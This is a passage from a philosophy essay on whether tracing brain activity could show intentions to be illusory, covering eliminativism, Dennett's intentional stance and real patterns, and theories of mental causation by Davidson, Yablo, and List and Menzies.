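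The successful predictions can't establish this view, just as predicting how light behaves can't show that there is no light. The finding that there is nothing in the rat's head except cells firing can't establish it either, since a physicalist who believes in intentions would expect exactly that. The philosopher Nicholas Shea finds representations in some of the same experiments. On his account, a brain state can represent something if it correlates with that thing or shares its structure, and if the animal's success depends on using that relation. Rosenberg accepts this as a description of how neuroscientists use the word "representation", but says that representation in this sense isn't aboutness. So the rat experiments don't help him persuade anyone who doubts his original argument about matter.

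He also says that the processes in the rat's brain "do exactly what beliefs do for the subject, without being anything like beliefs." The first half of that sentence is a damaging concession, because a functionalist would conclude from it alone that the processes are beliefs.

Rosenberg accepts that we seem to have thoughts about things. He asks readers to hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who visit, and then as a remark about going to see them. The two experiences differ, but he thinks the difference is only in the mental images. In *Disenchanted Naturalism*, Rosenberg (2015) attributes the illusion to evolution. He argues that our ancestors on the African savanna depended on anticipating other people and animals, and natural selection gave them the first quick and dirty device that worked. We still use it, and over short periods and with small numbers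 of people it works better than anything else we have. None of this shows that the device is wrong about what people are up to, since natural selection also gave us eyes, which we can generally trust.

### The charge that nobody could say so

Many philosophers think that eliminativists refute themselves by stating their view. The charge is older than the name "eliminative materialism". C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that anyone who calls our belief in mental states a mistake has to admit that people make misjudgments, which are themselves mental states.

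Eliminativists try to avoid this by choosing their words carefully. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, notes that Rosenberg takes care never to write "I believe that". But Feser objects that Rosenberg uses other words that cause the same problem, such as when he says the brain stores information and misinformation. Rosenberg later explained that he uses "information" in the engineer's sense, in which a signal carries information if it changes how probable something is. This answers the objection to "information", but a change in probability can't be false, so it is hard to see what *mis*information would be.

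Malcolm gives a more careful version of the charge against mechanism. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally. If mechanism is true, nobody does anything intentionally, so nobody asserts anything. Anyone who asserts mechanism therefore provides a counterexample to it. Malcolm compares this with saying "I am unconscious." A man who says that about himself must be wrong, though his doctor can say it about him and be right. But nobody can consistently assert mechanism. Retreating to "mechanism *may* be true" doesn't help, because that is also an assertion.

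Malcolm adds a second paradox, about reasons. Something could cause me to say that mechanism is true, but if I never do anything intentionally, nothing is *my* reason for saying it. So if I am right, I can't be saying it on rational grounds. Malcolm thinks the only consistent position for a mechanist is that mechanism is true of everyone else. Dennett similarly remarks that his Martians, who can predict everything, would have to see at least themselves as agents.

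Both paradoxes depend on Malcolm's earlier argument that mechanism rules out intentions. If a complete physical account is compatible with there being intentions, a mechanist can assert mechanism intentionally, and for good reasons, without absurdity. The paradoxes apply much better to eliminativism, because eliminativists deny outright that there are intentions.

In *Saving Belief*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1987) widens the charge and calls the danger "cognitive suicide". She argues that denying that anyone has beliefs threatens rational acceptance and error as well as assertion. If nobody believes anything, it is unclear what it would be to accept eliminativism because the evidence supports it. If no state of a person has content, it is unclear how anyone could be mistaken, including the people who think they have intentions. An eliminativist who wants to keep all three has to explain them without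 mentioning states that are about anything.

Baker agrees with the eliminativists that nobody can reduce beliefs and intentions to anything physical. The eliminativists conclude that there are none, but Baker concludes that we can't do without them, and so they need no foundation in physicalism.

### The vitalist's argument

Paul Churchland answers with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. A vitalist of the time might have replied to someone who denied this that, if there is no vital spirit, the denier doesn't have one either. He must then be dead, and the noises he makes mean nothing, so we needn't take them seriously.

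The vitalist assumes that nothing can be alive without vital spirit, which is what his opponent denies. Churchland thinks his own critics make the same mistake. They assume that words mean something only if they express beliefs and intentions, and this assumption is part of the theory he wants to replace. If the assumption and eliminativism together lead to absurdity, we could just as well give up the assumption.

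This reply is good but limited. It also answers the complaint that eliminativists have no alternative account of meaning, since opponents of vitalism were right even though they had no biochemistry to offer. *How not to refute eliminative materialism* (Taylor 1994) likewise rejects the arguments that eliminativism is incoherent, including Baker's.

The parallel is weaker in one respect. People could already tell the living from the dead by looking for breath and movement, and they posited vital spirit to explain the difference. It is less clear that we can tell assertions from other noises without bringing in intentions. If a woman and her parrot both say "The kettle's on", the obvious difference is that she means to tell us something. Churchland would have to mark that difference in some other way, and he may be able to, perhaps by how her utterance fits with the rest of what she does and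 how other people rely on it. But Malcolm's premise that asserting is intentional looks more like part of what we mean by "asserting" than like a theory about what underlies it.

The parallel with vitalism helps Rosenberg much less than it helps Churchland. The vitalist's opponent denied that there was a vital spirit but still accepted that things are alive. Churchland similarly denies that there are beliefs but hopes to keep some successor to meaning and rationality. Rosenberg, however, says that there is no linguistic meaning at all. This is like denying that anything is alive, and someone who denied that would have to explain how he is able to talk.

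A thought has content if there are conditions under which it would be true, and sentences have such conditions too. Paul Boghossian argued in 1990 that the best arguments against content in thoughts work equally well against content in sentences. Someone who accepts those arguments must conclude that no sentence is true or false, and therefore that the sentence "There are no beliefs" isn't true.

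Rosenberg replies that nobody has a satisfactory account of truth. Philosophers have failed for over a century to resolve paradoxes such as the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars, so he thinks an objection based on truth can't be decisive. But he still wants to say that neuroscience is better than folk psychology. He therefore supposes that some real property, which he calls being "eurt" ("true" spelt backwards), explains why successful theories predict well, and he leaves it to future research to identify that property. This may not help him much, because whatever explains why a theory of electrons predicts well presumably has something to do with how the theory is related to electrons, and such a relation would look a lot like aboutness.

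A milder kind of eliminativism avoids the charge of refuting itself. Serdal Tümkaya treats eliminativism as a method for doing science, and allows that the finished science may keep some everyday concepts. Slagle (2022), in *Against 'Against Slagle's Reading'*, grants that this version isn't self-defeating, but points out that it no longer threatens everyday psychology either.

### A limit on what anyone can assert

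Even if Malcolm is right that nobody can consistently assert that there are no intentions, it doesn't follow that there are any. For most of the earth's history there was no language on earth, although anyone who had said so at the time would have made the statement false. Malcolm accepts this point. He says that the earth might have been populated entirely by creatures whose every movement had a complete neural explanation, and that his paradoxes do not show mechanism to be false.

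One might argue that people make assertions and that asserting requires intentions, so there are intentions. This argument is valid, and most people would accept both premises. But an eliminativist won't accept that people assert things in the sense that requires intentions. He will say that people make noises that influence one another's behaviour in complicated ways, and that we have misdescribed what they are doing.

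In that respect speech is no different from any other action. If the woman filled her kettle in order to make tea, there are intentions, and we don't need an eliminativist's assertions to prove it. If an eliminativist can redescribe what she did as a mere movement that her neurons caused, he can redescribe his own lecture in the same way. That would undermine his claim to have given us reasons, which is a problem for him because he wants the lecture to persuade us. But it wouldn't tell us what is in anybody's brain.

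## The view that a predictor who sees only particles misses a real pattern

An eliminativist could describe a whole lecture as movements that neurons caused, and get every movement right. Daniel Dennett thinks that even a complete description of this kind would omit a pattern in what people do, which shows up only when we describe them as believing, wanting and intending things. On his view, to have an intention is to fit that pattern. So the technician's trace gives us no reason to doubt that the woman intends to make tea, even if nothing in the scan looks like an intention.

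### Three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea with a chess-playing computer. A person playing against it can predict its next move in three ways, which he calls stances. From the *physical stance*, she works out what the circuits will do, given their present state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the calculation would take far too long. From the *design stance*, she ignores the circuits, assumes the machine will run its program properly, and follows the program's instructions herself. From the *intentional stance*, she ignores the program too. She treats the computer as a rational player who wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expects it to make the move such a player ought to make.

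Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but riskier. A prediction from the design stance fails if a component breaks. One from the intentional stance also fails if the machine plays badly because its programmer did a poor job. If somebody floods the machine with water, only a prediction from the physical stance will work.

We take the intentional stance towards one another all day. Dennett's rules are to credit a person with the beliefs she ought to have, given what she has seen, and the desires she ought to have, such as for food and comfort. We then expect her to do what would satisfy those desires if her beliefs were true. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. He claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great quantity in this way really has beliefs and desires, and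 that having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

Dennett's view seems to credit too many things with beliefs and desires. If we say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, the intentional stance gives us predictions we could not get any other way.

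### Nozick's Martians

That answer brings back Nozick's objection about the Martians, who can predict everything we do from physics. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, and they can calculate days ahead what marks will appear on the paper that records the closing prices. They gain no predictions by treating us as agents, just as we gain none by treating the lectern as an agent. If something is an agent because treating it as one yields such a gain, then whether we are agents depends on who is predicting us.

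Dennett's early wording encouraged this reading. In 1971 he wrote that something counts as an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of whoever wants to predict it. Ten years later he tried to discourage the reading, arguing that although we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, how well it would work is an objective fact. A stone likewise has its weight whether or not anyone weighs it. But the older reading has lasted. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) still summarises the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

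Dennett replies to Nozick that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Unless the Martians see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, they don't know what mattered about his movements.

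He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including how the car avoids a collision by slowing at a junction five miles away, which the Earthling knows nothing about. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know that the man who got out to buy wine would get back into the car.

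An audience member at Oxford pointed out that a Martian who included the Earthling in his calculations would have foreseen the Earthling's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would see the words come out as if on a Ouija board, and would still not understand how someone so cut off from the traffic could produce a true sentence about it.

The contest shows that the Earthling has a shortcut, but not yet that the shortcut has to do with beliefs and desires. Someone who predicts that a river will reach the sea also skips an enormous calculation, even though a river has no beliefs or desires. The husband differs from a river in that his route depends on what he has been told. If his wife had said that there was already wine in the house, he would have driven past the shop.

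Dennett also notices a flaw in the story. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling is treating the Earthling as someone who makes claims and wants to win. We could repair the story by having the Earthling disguise himself as a Martian, but Dennett thinks the flaw is instructive because it shows that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate have to regard themselves as agents. The Martians might fail to notice that we are agents too, but they can't lack the concept of an agent. This doesn't show that the concept is true of anyone, since a belief that nobody can give up might still be false, so the case for applying it to us has to rest on the pattern.

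### When a pattern is real

Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, so Dennett needs a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them bit by bit. He takes this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. For example, a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the dots are random, no shorter description is possible. But if they form five black bars, we can say "ten rows, each with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on". We can even list a few stray dots as exceptions and still use far fewer than 900 bits.

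Calling the picture "F" and sending one letter would not work, because a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and some of those names would be as long as the full list.

Whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on who is looking or whether anyone ever thinks of it, and Dennett needs this point to answer Nozick. The bars would still be there even if creatures with different eyes didn't notice them.

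His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, so anyone who knows the state of every cell at one step can calculate all the later steps.

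Five cells in the right arrangement make a *glider*:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. X . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . X .    X . X .    . . X .    . X . .    . . X .
X X X .    . X X .    X . X .    . . X X    . . . X
. . . .    . X . .    . X X .    . X X .    . X X X
```

At step 0, the leftmost cell in the second row is off, but three of its neighbours are on, so it comes on at step 1. The cell to its right has five neighbours on, so it stays off. To calculate a whole step this way, we have to check the 22 cells that are on or next to one that is on. Four steps take 88 checks, and 400 steps take 8,800. But by step 4 the original shape has reappeared one cell down and one to the right. Once we know this, we can say immediately that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right.

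A frame-by-frame record of those 400 steps on a grid 200 cells square would take 16 million bits. We could replace it with a description of the glider's four shapes, its starting point and its direction. By Dennett's test, the glider is a real pattern, although gliders don't appear in Conway's rule and no cell ever moves. An arrangement of cells called an eater can destroy a glider in four steps, so the glider rule holds only if nothing gets in the way. The same condition applies to Malcolm's principle that a man who wants his hat will climb the ladder.

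However, Conway's rule together with the first frame is also a short description of the record, and it has no exceptions. The glider rule mainly saves calculation, and Dennett switches between saving bits and saving calculation without distinguishing them. The glider still passes his test, because more than one description can be shorter than the full list. But a Martian who can calculate without effort doesn't need a shortcut, so if he is missing something, it must be more than that.

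Dennett extends the example to a chess-playing computer built out of gliders and other arrangements, which would take a screen about three kilometres across to display. Someone who knew only Conway's rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to find White's next move. Someone who realised that the computer was playing chess could predict it by working out White's best move. The comparison with people is imperfect. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about linguistic structure in brains and neural networks, points out that the Game of Life is simple underneath, whereas beliefs and desires are notoriously complex underneath. But the example shows that a complete physics can leave room for a further true description, even when nothing is hidden.

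### What a complete predictor would miss

*Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) better explains what the Martians would miss. In its example, a wire connects two boxes. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Scientists find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 on-off pulses down the wire. They open the boxes, find an ordinary computer in each, and trace every press from the button to the light. They still can't say what all the strings that turn on the red light have in common.

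Then the two builders arrive and explain that each computer holds a huge store of facts, written in its own code. Button *a* makes the first computer send an English sentence that is true according to its store, and button *b* makes it send a false one. The second computer checks the sentence against its own store and flashes red for true and green for false. Now anyone can turn on the red light by sending "Houses are bigger than peanuts" in the right code. Before this, the scientists could explain every flash, but not why button *a* always produced a red one.

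Some purely physical description must cover all the strings that turn on the red light, even if it is only an enormous list. In *Get Real*, a reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) accepts this and asks, "So what?" We could make such a list for "herbivore" or "haemoglobin", and nobody concludes from this that herbivores don't exist. A predictor with the list would get every case right but still not know why the cases belong together.

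A woman making tea would boil water in a saucepan if her kettle leaked. If the tap were dry, she would open a bottle of water, and if she were out of tea, she might try next door. A Martian who sees only particles could calculate what would happen in each case, and he might notice that nearly all of them end with a cup of tea. If he then used this pattern to work out what she would do in a case he hadn't calculated, he would be treating her as wanting tea, whatever word he used for it. This argument works even if the Martian can calculate instantly. It assumes that a regularity can still need explaining after we have explained every instance of it. Someone who rejects that assumption will say that the Martian misses nothing.

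### Thermostats and lecterns

The lectern example has a mathematical counterpart. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider systems purely in terms of their inputs and outputs. They prove that a system behaves deterministically if and only if there is some environment and some goal for which its behaviour is the single best policy. Every deterministic device therefore behaves as a perfectly rational agent with some goal would. They question whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), they describe the states they attribute to such systems as combining features of beliefs and desires.

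The theorem is a problem for anyone who thinks that fitting *some* goal is enough, but Dennett asks for more. We can always find a goal that fits by copying the behaviour into it, as we did when we decided that the lectern wanted to stay put, but then we learn nothing new from the goal. We can make this precise by comparing two kinds of description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, by listing which inputs produce which outputs, or as an agent, by stating what the system is trying to achieve. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour. If simpler descriptions start out more probable, the lectern should count as a device.

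But a description can be short without being about anyone's goals. A program that makes zip files shortens a text by finding repeated strings, without identifying what the text is about. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) concludes from such cases that compression always reflects some structure, but that compression alone doesn't show what has been understood. The neighbour who has seen the woman fill her kettle at eight on three hundred mornings can also describe those mornings briefly, as a habit.

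Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a condition that deals with this. We should explain behaviour by what an animal wants only if this unites episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we don't need to say that it wants food. But if an animal reacts to many different sights and smells with many different movements, and all they share is that they tend to get it food, we have a reason to say that it wants food. The woman with her kettle, saucepan and bottled water easily meets this condition, but a thermostat doesn't, because a drop in temperature always makes it do the same thing.

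Dennett himself prefers to count the thermostat as a believer, at the bottom of a scale. Its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about rooms, because the same mechanism connected to a water tank would control the water level instead. Suppose we give it eyes that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, it would work in fewer other places, and we would have better reason to say that its states are about this room. He thinks there is no single point at which real belief begins. Bennett's condition is also a matter of degree, but some things can fail it entirely. That fits better with Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern.

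### From usefulness to existence

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, object that a stance can't create or remove a fact. Whether forests are there to stop soil from washing away, in whatever sense ecology allows, doesn't depend on a story in which Father Erosion wants the soil and the Tree Fairy defends it. They are criticizing Dennett's 1987 statement that "strictly speaking" there are no beliefs or desires, only ways of talking that we can't do without.

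According to *Real Patterns*, a pattern makes it true that the broker wants 500 shares, and that pattern is there whether or not anyone takes a stance. Without this part of his view, the objection would be decisive. Bennett advises him to stop talking about stances, because it makes him sound like less of a realist than he is. The philosopher Christian List goes further and uses the success of the intentional stance to argue for outright realism.

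Fodor and Lepore also deny that these predictions depend on assuming that people are rational. I can predict that tomorrow's newspaper will arrive because the newsboy intends to deliver it and people usually do what they intend. I needn't ask whether delivering it is rational for him. I can also predict that a chess player will fall for the same trap again, which isn't rational. This is a good point about intentions in particular, because once a person has settled on doing something, we can predict what she will do without going back over her reasons. It suggests that intentions follow regularities of their own and aren't just part of an idealised picture of a rational agent.

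Fodor thinks beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in behaviour is matched by a pattern in the brain, made up of something like sentences. Dennett replies that the existence of a pattern in behaviour and the existence of a matching one in the brain are separate claims, and that doubting the second gives us no reason to doubt the first. He gives Churchland the same answer. He accepts that sentences about beliefs give only a rough measure of something in the brain with a very different structure, but thinks beliefs are still real enough if the measure predicts well. Churchland is betting that neuroscientists will find a pattern so much better that everyone will give up the old one, and Dennett offers to take the bet. A neural description might well predict more, but it could be nearly as long as the full list and far too cumbersome to use.

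Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne call Dennett's view a kind of logical behaviourism, and Dennett answers them in *Get Real*. One disputed case is Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Its behaviour fits the pattern, but it doesn't seem to be thinking. Dennett gives little weight to cases that are merely conceivable. He points out that magnets attract iron and have a certain internal alignment, and physicists don't need to decide what they would call an object with only one of these features. He adds that in the real world such a table could exist only if somebody intelligent had worked out the replies beforehand. Similarly, if Oscar Wilde had lain awake preparing witty answers to possible questions, they would still have been his jokes.

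In this second reply, Dennett concedes more than he admits. If the wit belongs to whoever wrote the table, then fitting the pattern doesn't show that the machine has intentions of its own. To find out whose intentions they are, we would have to look inside the machine or into its history. So a physical trace can matter, because it could show that what looked like the machine's intention was its author's.

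Georges Rey calls the view "superficialism". His dispute with Dennett is mostly about consciousness, but Dennett's answer applies more widely. Dennett imagines people who talk about "fatigues" as if they were things, and who ask visiting scientists where fatigues go during sleep. Scientists who know all about tired muscles have nothing left to discover that would answer the question. Some questions about intentions may be similar, such as exactly which millisecond the woman's intention began in. Bennett makes the related point that "she wants tea" can be true even if no separate item in her is the desire. Dennett's argument supports the truth of "she intends to make tea" much better than it supports the existence of a separate item that is the intention.

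### What is left for the observer to decide

If having an intention just means fitting the pattern, then people do have intentions, even if the Martians ignore the pattern. A person can still misreport her intentions on this view, because what she says about her reasons is only part of what she does, and the rest may count as evidence against it. Dennett also thinks that intentions have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York will understand it, and he thinks that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a cause. Whether he is right depends on what it takes for an intention to cause something.

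Dennett accepts a limited kind of observer-dependence. Suppose Brown and Jones each attribute a different set of beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both predict her behavior well, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett thinks this needn't show that he has described her real beliefs, because Jones has been right on other occasions and neither can improve his account. Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can lead to different predictions about what she will do, even when no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

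He admits that what happened in Ella's brain just before she acted would support Brown's account. He sets this aside because Brown and Jones could use it only by giving up the intentional stance. But the technician has this evidence. If the scans showed a distinctive state before the acts that Brown calls decisions, but not before those that Jones calls decisions, we would have a good reason to prefer Brown's account. There would then be no fact of the matter only in cases where the scans supported neither account. The woman in the kitchen is not a borderline case, because she says she wants tea, has checked that there is milk, and would reach for a saucepan if the kettle leaked.

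## The view that the traced state is the intention

Dennett can hold that the woman intends to make tea without saying which state of her brain, if any, is the intention. Other philosophers hold that her intention is one of the states the technician finds in tracing what leads to her movement. A complete trace would then include the intention, so it would not show that the intention is an illusion.

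### Goldman's reply to Malcolm

In his 1969 reply to Malcolm, Alvin Goldman agrees that an intention can cause a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it, leaving aside cases where a second cause also suffices. He also allows that a neural state may suffice for the movement, but he denies that the intention would then be unnecessary.

Suppose a law of nature connects wanting the hat with neural state q, so that the man on the ladder never has one without the other. State q is enough to make him climb. But if he had not wanted his hat, he would not have been in state q, and he would have stayed on the ground unless something else had moved his legs. His want was therefore still necessary, even though state q was sufficient.

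State q must guarantee that he wants his hat, but he could perhaps also want it while in some other state, r. The argument still works, provided that he wouldn't have climbed the ladder in any state without that want.

This removes Malcolm's reason for saying that the man would have climbed anyway, though an epiphenomenalist could accept Goldman's law too. Kim raises another difficulty in a passage reprinted in the blog post *quote of day* (2011). If the want and the neural state are two events, and each suffices for the climb, the climb seems to have one cause too many. Goldman can answer that a law binds the two together, but the more he relies on the law, the less they look like independent explanations. It is also unclear why each should count as a whole cause rather than half of one. Kim finds it implausible that a desire could act on the muscles directly, as if by telekinesis, without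 working through the neurons. He thinks that anyone who starts from Goldman's position will end up saying either that the want and the neural state are the same thing or that one depends on the other.

### One event with two descriptions

Davidson says the intention and the traced state are the same thing. He assumes that the woman's intention caused her arm to move. He holds that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers both events. He also holds that no strict law connects mental events, described as mental, with physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* gives several reasons for this second claim, including the role of rationality in how we describe the mind. The covering law must therefore be physical, and a physical law can cover her intention only if the intention has a physical description. So the intention is a physical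 event. "She settled on tea" and a long report about her neurons describe the same event, much as "the loudest noise of the evening" and "the waiter's dropping the tray" might.

Botting (2017), in *The Logic of Intending and Predicting*, describes everyday explanations of action as sketches, which assume that some law exists without stating it, so nobody has to know the law to give one. He notes that natural scientists often make do with sketches too. He also adds to Davidson's reply about the logical ties between intentions and actions. The logical tie, that only taking a bath can fulfil an intention to take a bath, holds between what the intention is about and a type of action. The causal relation holds between two particular events, a person's coming to have the intention and her getting into the bath, and either could have happened without the other.

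Davidson's critics reply that his view makes an event's mental description irrelevant to what the event causes. An event has many properties, and not all of them matter to its effects. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor, 1997) discusses Fred Dretske's example of a brick that breaks a window. The fact that the brick was made in Hoboken has nothing to do with the window breaking. Similarly, a shop accepts a $20 bill because of how it looks and would accept a good forgery too, so the fact that the bill is genuine seems to make no difference. Perhaps the event in the woman's brain moves her arm only because of its electrical properties, and the fact that it is an intention is just as irrelevant.

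Dretske himself answers that meaning explains how the brain came to have the connections it has. Through evolution or learning, a brain state comes to cause running away because it indicates danger. Lalor thinks this concedes too much, since the meaning still plays no part on the particular occasion when someone runs.

A dispute about blueprints suggests a better answer. John Searle claims that a blueprint helps to cause a house through what it represents and not through, say, its chemical composition. Botting objects that the builders respond to light reflected from the page, and that the same plan in invisible ink would have had no effect on them. He is right that the plan can't work without some visible form. But the builders would have put up the same house if the architect had drawn the plan in black ink instead of blue, and a different house if she had drawn a different plan in blue.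 To find out which property of a cause matters, we have to ask what would have happened if that property had been different.

### Two conditions for making a difference

Stephen Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, who pecks at a crimson target. She would have pecked just as readily at a scarlet one, so the target's being red must have mattered. The exclusion argument implies that it did nothing, because the target's being crimson was enough to make her peck. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo proposes that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, containing enough to bring the effect about and nothing superfluous. One candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off crimson, so red is the better candidate.

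James Woodward reaches a similar result by thinking about experiments. On his account, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, which means altering it from outside in a way that affects the second only through the first. A barometer's falling needle therefore doesn't cause the storm, because pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring one.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn these ideas into a pair of conditions, which List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, later puts in everyday terms. On this account, a mental state makes the difference to an action if it meets both conditions:

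1. Without the mental state, the person would not have acted that way.
2. With it, the person would still have acted that way had the circumstances been slightly different.

When we apply the first condition, we can't reason backwards from a missing effect to a missing cause. For example, we can't argue that if the barometer needle had stayed up, the air pressure must have been high, and so there would have been no storm.

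Suppose a volunteer sits in front of two keys and presses the left one. Any of neural states 1 to 100 could carry the intention to press left, and any of states 101 to 200 could carry the intention to press right. On this occasion he is in state 37. Suppose also that if he had not been in state 37, he would have been in state 38, which differs from it only in when a few neurons fire. There are three candidates for the cause of his pressing left.

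| Candidate | Without it, would he have failed to press left? | With it, in similar circumstances, would he press left? |
|---|---|---|
| His intention to press left | Yes | Yes |
| State 37 | No, state 38 would have done the same | Yes |
| His intention to press one key or the other | Yes | No, he might press right |

Only the intention to press left meets both conditions. State 37 contains too much detail, and the intention to press one key or the other contains too little.

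Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for particular places. Their program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. List and Menzies, who take the example from Woodward, point out that the recordings were averages of how often each neuron fired. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so many detailed patterns can encode the same intention. If the monkey's neurons had fired in a slightly different order, it would presumably still have reached for the same target.

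### If the nearest alternative had been another intention

Whether state 37 meets both conditions depends on what would have replaced it. Suppose the volunteer was torn between the keys, and that without state 37 he would have gone into state 140 and pressed right. Then he would not have pressed left without state 37, so state 37 meets both conditions.

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, constructs a case of this kind for the pigeon. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk into a box and pull one out at random. They draw the crimson disk, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue and she wouldn't have pecked, so its being crimson made a difference. Jäger thinks this result is wrong, because only the contents of the box have changed and the particular shade is no more relevant than before.

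But this doesn't count against the intention. It is still true that the volunteer would not have pressed left if he had not intended to, and the second condition hasn't changed either. The torn volunteer's intention therefore makes a difference, and so does state 37. List and Menzies accept that both can be causes in such a case, and prove that this happens exactly when the action depends on the intention's precise physical form as well as on the intention. They conclude that whether a neural cause excludes a mental one depends on the particular system, so philosophers can't settle it just by analysing the concept of a cause.

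Jäger prefers to change the test. To find out whether state 37 was required, he imagines it absent while keeping the intention to press left, even if that isn't what would actually have happened. The volunteer would still have pressed left, so state 37 wasn't required. In a similar example from Yablo, Socrates is such a messy drinker that he can only guzzle his hemlock, so without the guzzling there would have been no drinking and no death. Even so, drinking the hemlock killed him, and how he drank it made no difference. Jäger's test gives more intuitive answers than the original, though he has to exclude artificial candidates such as "the target is red or has a worm on it". It also implies that an intention and the state that carries it can never both be difference-makers for the same action.

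Suppose instead that only state 37 makes the volunteer press with a force of exactly 1.2 newtons, and the other 99 make him press a little harder or softer. Then state 37 makes the difference to his pressing *with that force*, and his intention doesn't, since he could have had the same intention and pressed harder. List and Menzies allow for this too. So the view supports the claim that his intention caused him to press the left key, but not that it caused every detail of how his finger moved. That seems acceptable, because people don't form intentions about tenths of a newton.

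Jäger also complains that the second condition is vague. If "similar circumstances" include only the actual ones, then even the intention to press one key or the other meets it, since he had that intention and did press left. If they include circumstances in which his hand cramps, then the intention to press left fails it. List and Menzies reply, following Woodward, that the relevant variations depend on the context and the science in question, but they don't say exactly which ones to include. The vagueness matters little for the choice between the intention and state 37, because state 37 failed the first condition, not the second.

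### "One of these 100 states" as a physical cause

A physicalist might point out that being in any one of states 1 to 100 is a better neural candidate than state 37. The volunteer would have pressed left if he had been in one of those states, and would not have otherwise, so this candidate meets both conditions just as the intention does. If it is a physical property distinct from the intention, Kim can ask again what is left for the intention to do.

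One reply is that the 100 states have nothing in common apart from the intention. Yablo quotes W. V. O. Quine on a cat that wants to get onto a particular roof. The physiological states that would count as wanting this form "a gerrymandered range", which no manageable anatomical description could capture. John Campbell, whom List quotes, makes a similar point that there are no variables at the physical level we could adjust to get systematic changes in what people do.

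This is doubtful as a general claim. Andersen's program found that the monkeys' detailed firing patterns had a set of average firing rates in common, and these rates are physical quantities. Even if no short neural description existed, a long description could still describe something physical.

A better reply is to deny that there are two candidates. The volunteer's intention to press left may simply *be* the property of being in one of those 100 states. Jäger suggests that physicalists like List and Menzies should perhaps accept that mental properties are long disjunctions like this. He adds that they are nothing like "red or has a worm on it", because being in pain seems a more natural category than any of the very detailed neural states that could realize it. On this view, the intention is physical but described at a coarser level than state 37. Kim's own proposal for reducing intentions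 to brain states has much the same result.

If other people, other species or machines can also intend to press left, the list would need more than 100 entries, but that is no reason to doubt that this volunteer's intention made a difference.

Yablo has a different account, in which being in state 37 is one specific way of having the intention, as being crimson is one specific way of being red. Several philosophers think the comparison fails. For instance, *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that specific versions of one general property have to rule each other out, as crimson and scarlet do, and that the physical states behind a mental state don't meet this requirement. List and Menzies don't need the comparison, because they assume only that what someone intends can't differ without some physical difference.

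### Explaining and producing

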